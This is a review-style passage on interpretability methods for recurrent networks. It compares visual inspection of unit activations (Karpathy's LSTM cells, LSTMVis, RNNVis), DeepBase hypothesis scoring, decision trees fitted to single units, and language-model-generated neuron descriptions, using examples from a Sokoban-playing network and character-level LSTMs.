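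In a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, individual units were clearer than the features found by sparse autoencoders. The network's hidden state consists of channels, each with one value for every square of the board. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports results from sparse autoencoders trained on the 32 channel values at each square. Every readable feature already existed in a single channel. Features that predict the next move had an F1 on average 5.9 percentage points lower than the matching channels. One channel predicted moves to the left with an F1 of 85.1%, compared with 76.2% for the sparse feature. One possible reason is that this network uses LSTM gates, which act on each coordinate separately. The network may also have little need for superposition, since it has 32 channels per layer and the game is fairly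 simple.

In their later study of the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by eye and labelled 75 of them. Twenty track the future path of a box in one direction, and 29 combine two or more directions. Changing the channels for box movement redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% when using a probe trained on the whole hidden state. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to channels that are merely correlated with the plan.

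None of these studies of newer recurrent models fits a tree to a unit or a sparse feature, and no published work seems to do so for Mamba, RWKV or xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM. The Sokoban channels would be a good place to start, since a tree could express "a box will leave this square to the left or upwards" as two rules joined by OR. The feature set would have to include the agent's later moves. Using future features would be a mistake for a text network, but the Sokoban network chooses its own moves, and its hidden state can contain them before it makes them.

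## Trees compared with looking at activations

Researchers labelled 75 channels of the Sokoban network by looking at displays of their activations. The best-known examples of readable units in text networks also came from visual inspection, a year before Krakovna and Doshi-Velez proposed trees as a more systematic alternative.

### Colouring text by activation

Karpathy and colleagues ran trained LSTMs over text and coloured each character by the value of one memory cell, tanh(c_t), from red at −1 to blue at +1. A person then looks for a pattern in the coloured text. One cell started each line at a high value and fell slowly until the next newline, so it seemed to measure line length. Others turned on inside quotations, inside comments and strings, or inside the brackets after an `if`. Another grew stronger as code became more deeply indented.

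They also had some evidence that the network uses line length. In their copy of *War and Peace*, a line ends about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted these line endings much better than a model that saw only the last 20 characters. This shows that the network as a whole tracks line length, but not that it relies on that cell.

Karpathy showed more examples in a 2015 blog post, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*. These pictures show the hidden state, which Krakovna's trees also predict, instead of the cell state. In a network trained on Wikipedia, one hidden unit was on inside web addresses. Another turned on at the second of the two square brackets that open a link and stayed on inside the link. A third changed roughly linearly from the start of a link to its end, and a fourth switched off sharply after the first "w" of "www". A ten-character tree could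 probably describe the fourth in a few questions, but it would have trouble with the others whenever the address or link was long.

Karpathy chose units he found interesting and notes that many others were not interpretable. He calls some of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is largely a distributed representation.

### How many units a person can read

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez credit Karpathy and colleagues with an estimate that 10% of cells are readable, but that figure does not appear in the 2015 paper or its 2016 workshop version. Both say only that "multiple interpretable cells" exist. Karpathy's blog post puts the share at about 5%. It's unclear where the 10% came from.

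In a layer of 512 cells, 5% would be about 26 cells and 10% about 51. Nobody can check either figure, because both lack a definition of "interpretable" and a list of the cells. The share also depends heavily on the network, since the Sokoban researchers could label 78% of their channels.

A cell that stays on throughout a quotation of 230 characters is very unlikely to be an accident of random weights, because an untrained LSTM forgets nearly everything within about ten characters. If the cells responded only to the current character, even 5% might not mean much, since by the earlier estimate about 5% of the units in an untrained network would seem to respond to spaces.

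### Tools that make looking more systematic

Scrolling through coloured text shows one unit at a time. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) describes an interactive tool that starts from the text instead. The user selects a span, such as a phrase, and sets a threshold, and the tool finds the units that stay above it throughout the span. The user can also require the units to be below the threshold just before or just after the span. The tool then searches the rest of the corpus for spans where many of the same units are on and displays the 50 best matches. Anything the matches have in common may be what the units track.

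In one example, the user selected "a very marked improvement" in a word-level LSTM with 650 units per layer. The matches were all noun phrases, although they started with different words. Strobelt and colleagues stress that the tool can't confirm a hypothesis based on such matches. They tested this one separately by recording which units were on for each phrase in an annotated collection. The patterns of active units largely separated noun phrases from verb phrases.

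A drawback of the threshold is that a unit that responds by dropping to −0.9 counts as off, whereas Karpathy's colours would show the drop clearly. The display also becomes hard to read above about 500 units. Strobelt and colleagues found that single units in text networks rarely had a clear meaning, apart from a few for quotes, brackets and commas. Single units were much clearer in a network trained on chord sequences from pop songs, where some turned on at the start of a standard progression and off when it resolved.

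*LSTMVis* also includes a test on an artificial language where the right answer is known. The language's strings contain brackets nested up to four levels deep and digits that always equal the current nesting level. Strobelt and colleagues selected `(4`, the start of a stretch at level four, and found several units that seemed to track that level.

A unit that detects the character 4 could produce much the same picture, since a 4 appears only at level four. Sellam and colleagues found units that seemed to do this when they used the same language to test their system DeepBase. They trained a 16-unit network and pushed four of its units to indicate whether the level was four. Then they replaced a 4 either with another digit, which should leave a level detector's output unchanged, or with an opening bracket, which should change it. Both replacements affected the four units about equally, which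 suggests that the units had learned to detect the character.

The DeepBase test does not refute the result in *LSTMVis*, which comes from a different network. The units in *LSTMVis* were also on at the opening bracket, before any 4, and in an empty pair of brackets. The replacements in the DeepBase test also create strings that the language does not allow, and the network may have reacted to that. Still, it is hard to tell by eye whether a unit tracks the character 4 or level four. A tree could separate these explanations on ordinary text if it had both "the current character is 4" and "the level is four" as features, because the two differ at every bracket that opens level four.

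RNNVis, the tool described in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, summarises each unit by the words that change it most. For word w and unit i, it calculates

```
s_i(w) = average of (h_t − h_(t-1)) for unit i, over all steps where the word is w
```

and lists the words with the largest values, positive or negative. For an LSTM it uses the cell state by default. In one language model, two cells both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. RNNVis also groups units and words that go together, so that a person can examine hundreds of units at once.

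This helped to find a problem that nobody had listed. In a network trained to classify restaurant reviews, the display of negative words lacked obvious ones such as "bad" and "worst". The researchers found that the data had about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained the network, the missing words appeared, and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%. Some of that rise may come from a change in the test data, since they seem to have rebalanced the whole dataset.

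DeepBase replaces looking at activations with scoring every unit against hypotheses. The user writes each hypothesis as a function that gives every character a number, and DeepBase can also generate hypotheses from a grammar. For each grammatical rule, one hypothesis is 1 over all the text the rule covers, and another is 1 only at the first and last characters. Scoring Krakovna's comment units against such a pair for comments would show whether they stay on for the whole comment or respond only to its opening and closing marks.

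Sellam and colleagues also ran DeepBase on the 1,000 encoder units of a translation network and on an untrained copy, a control that the 2016 tree study lacked. Only the trained network had units that correlated strongly with a hypothesis, including one unit that tracked sentence length.

### A quotation and a second letter

Karpathy and colleagues found a cell that stays on for a quotation of 230 characters. When text is coloured by the activation of such a cell, everything between the quotation marks is blue and the rest is red, so a reader will suggest "inside a quotation" within seconds.

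A tree with a ten-character window does badly on the same cell, as it did on the comment unit, because the opening mark is outside the window at about 220 of the 230 positions. Even when a mark is inside the window, the tree may need another split on the neighbouring character, since some texts use the same straight mark to open and close quotations. The printed rules would be long, and a reader might never guess that the cell tracks quotations.

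The tree does better than looking at activations when a unit responds to a combination of nearby characters. Suppose a unit is 1 when the current character is a vowel and the second letter of a word, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that a 1,000-character text has 300 vowels and 180 positions with a space two places back. The unit is 1 at the 100 positions where both conditions hold.

In coloured text, the letters that light up are scattered and all vowels. A reader might well conclude that the unit tracks vowels, but that rule has a precision of only 0.33 and an F1 of 0.50. A more careful reader might suggest "second letters", which has an F1 of 0.71. RNNVis, applied to characters, would probably list the vowels and miss the position, because it averages over all the preceding context. DeepBase would give "second letter" a correlation of 0.71 and "vowel" 0.51, but would find the combination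 of the two only if somebody had written it as a hypothesis.

The tree needs just two questions:

```
Is the character two places back a space?
  no  → 0
  yes → Is the current character a vowel?
          yes → 1
          no  → 0
```

The first question alone gives an R² of 0.51, so CART finds it easily, and adding the second raises R² to 1, without anyone having to think of the combination in advance. People can spot some combinations by eye, as Karpathy did with the unit that turns on only after a second square bracket. But that unit then stays on for the whole link, so its starting point is much easier to see than a pattern of single letters.

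### The methods side by side

| | Coloured text | DeepBase | Tree with a ten-character window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a property nobody listed | Yes, if a person recognises it | No | Only combinations of recent characters |
| Seeing long memory | Yes | Only if a hypothesis covers it | Mostly not |
| Covering every unit | Slow in large networks | Yes | Yes |
| Checkable score | No | Yes | Yes, R² or F1 on held-out text |
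| Resisting wishful reading | Poorly | Fairly well, apart from chance matches | Fairly well, if the full tree and its score are reported |
| Cost per unit | Minutes of a person's time | Little computing, once the hypotheses exist | Little computing, then time to read the rules |

*LSTMVis* has most of the strengths and weaknesses of coloured text, but finds further examples much faster. RNNVis covers every unit, but doesn't measure how well its word lists predict the activation.

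The lack of a score matters because people see so little of the text. If somebody looks at a random sample of 20 quotations and the cell is on in all of them, it could still be off in up to 14% of all quotations, at the 95% confidence level. The sample is rarely random, since people tend to show the passages where the pattern is clearest. They may also not look closely at the text between quotations, where the cell might turn on for some other reason.

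Sellam and colleagues illustrate the problem with a plot of four units' activations on the start of a database query. One unit seems to dip at spaces, another seems to mirror it, and a third tends to be active within certain words. They call these observations guesses based on a small string. DeepBase scores such hypotheses instead, but its experiments compare up to 194,560 pairs of units and hypotheses, so some pairs may score well by chance. The replacement test with brackets and digits is one of its safeguards against this.

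Trees also leave some room for wishful interpretation, because a person still has to summarize ten questions in a phrase such as "mostly tracks comments" and can give too much weight to the questions that fit it. With a tree, however, anyone can turn the phrase back into a rule and calculate its F1.

At two minutes per unit, a person needs about 17 hours to look through 500 units. DeepBase took at most 10.3 minutes in speed tests on networks that complete database queries, and 55.1 minutes in one analysis of a translation network. Fitting 500 trees can also be automated, and sorting them by R² lets a person start with those that predict well. Writing good hypotheses or features takes time, but the same set works for every unit.

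No published study seems to have compared trees and visual inspection on the same units. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez used both trees and coloured text, but their colours show clusters of the whole hidden state, so they can't be compared with the tree for a single unit. A fair comparison would show one group of people text coloured by each unit's activation and another group the trees for the same units. Both groups would write down when they expect each unit to be on, and the researchers would score these predictions on new text. The units should be chosen at random, because a sample of well-known quotation and bracket cells would favour visual inspection.

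### Descriptions written by language models

A language model can examine the activations instead of a person. The researcher collects the passages where a unit is most active, marks the activations, and asks the model to describe what the passages have in common. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, this approach began with a 2023 project by Bills and colleagues to label all the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and many researchers have since extended it. Like a person, the model can suggest a property that nobody listed in advance, and it can do so for thousands of units.

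The descriptions also need to be tested. In a simulation test, a second model reads only the description and predicts the activation at each token of some other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In a fuzzing test, the second model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language instead of free prose, explains why one score is not enough. A detection test checks whether the description matches passages where the feature is active. This penalises descriptions that are too narrow, but can miss that a description is slightly too broad. A clarity test has a model generate text from the description and checks whether this text activates the feature, which penalises descriptions that are too broad but can miss slightly narrow ones.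 The F1 of a tree's rule on ordinary text covers both kinds of error because it combines precision and recall.

High scores can also come from the way researchers build the test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examines stored fuzzing tests for 500 sparse features in GPT-2 small. The language models that judged the descriptions had a balanced accuracy of 0.838, where guessing gives 0.5. A rule that ignored the descriptions and only counted marked tokens scored 0.969, because the software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the wrong examples and 1.9 in the right ones. This rule had to be given the number of marks in the wrong examples, but a version without that information scored 0.902 on another 500 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

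The judges don't seem to have used this shortcut, since removing it left one judge's score about the same. But a score of 0.838 is hard to interpret as evidence for a description when a rule that ignores the description can score higher. The study shows that the absolute scores mean little, but not that published rankings of features are wrong.

The descriptions contained some information about activations on ordinary text, but not much. Over 49 features, predictions from the right description had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations, compared with 0.013 for shuffled descriptions. A correlation of 0.331 corresponds to an R² of about 0.11, even with the best rescaling of the predictions. For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons from the 2023 project, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of only 0.160. Predicting the passage's average activation for every token would have given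 0.288.

Comparing these figures with those for the OthelloGPT trees, many of which had an R² above 0.7, would be unfair because Othello has a small set of known board features and English does not. The figures also come from GPT-2, a transformer, so they may not carry over to an LSTM's hidden units. Still, they suggest that a language model's description is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a finding.

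### Looking first, then fitting a tree

It makes sense to combine the two methods by looking at activations to find possible properties and then using trees to test them. The researcher first divides the documents into one set for looking and fitting and another for the final test. Looking counts as fitting because a pattern that someone notices in a document will fit that document well.

The researcher next fits an ordinary tree to every unit, using the ten-character window. Units with a high R² may need no further features. For the rest, the researcher colours text by h_t, the activation the tree predicts. The text should include random passages, passages where the tree makes large errors, and passages where the unit is most active. *LSTMVis* or a language model can then help suggest what the unit tracks.

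The researcher then writes the suggestion as a feature, together with its likeliest rivals. For the quotation cell, one candidate is "inside a quotation". Another is "an odd number of quotation marks so far", which would describe a cell that simply flips at every mark. The two agree on most text, but English books usually repeat the opening mark when a speech continues in a new paragraph, without closing the paragraph before it. If every earlier quotation has both its marks, the candidates predict:

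| Position in the text | Inside a quotation | Odd number of marks so far |
|---|---|---|
| First paragraph of a speech | on | on |
| Second paragraph of the speech | on | off |
| Narration after the speech | off | on |

A novel with a few long speeches contains enough of these cases to tell the two apart, but a person looking at coloured text might never reach one.

After adding both features, the researcher refits the tree with the same maximum number of leaves. If the interpretation was right, the tree should split on one of the candidates near the root, and R² should rise sharply. If R² hardly changes, the pattern was wrong or already covered by the window. When there are many candidates, screening them first by correlation, as DeepBase does, is quicker but can miss features that help only in combination.

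The last step is to score both trees, with and without the new feature, on the documents set aside at the start, and to edit some text, for instance by deleting an opening quotation mark. The cell should then stay off through the words that follow, unless it relies on other signs of speech. If the scores or the edited text lead to another candidate feature, testing it requires new documents.

In a large network, the first round of trees can also help identify which units to look at first. The best candidates are units whose trees have a low R² but whose activations correlate strongly with their own activations 20 characters earlier. These units are storing information that the ten-character window doesn't show.
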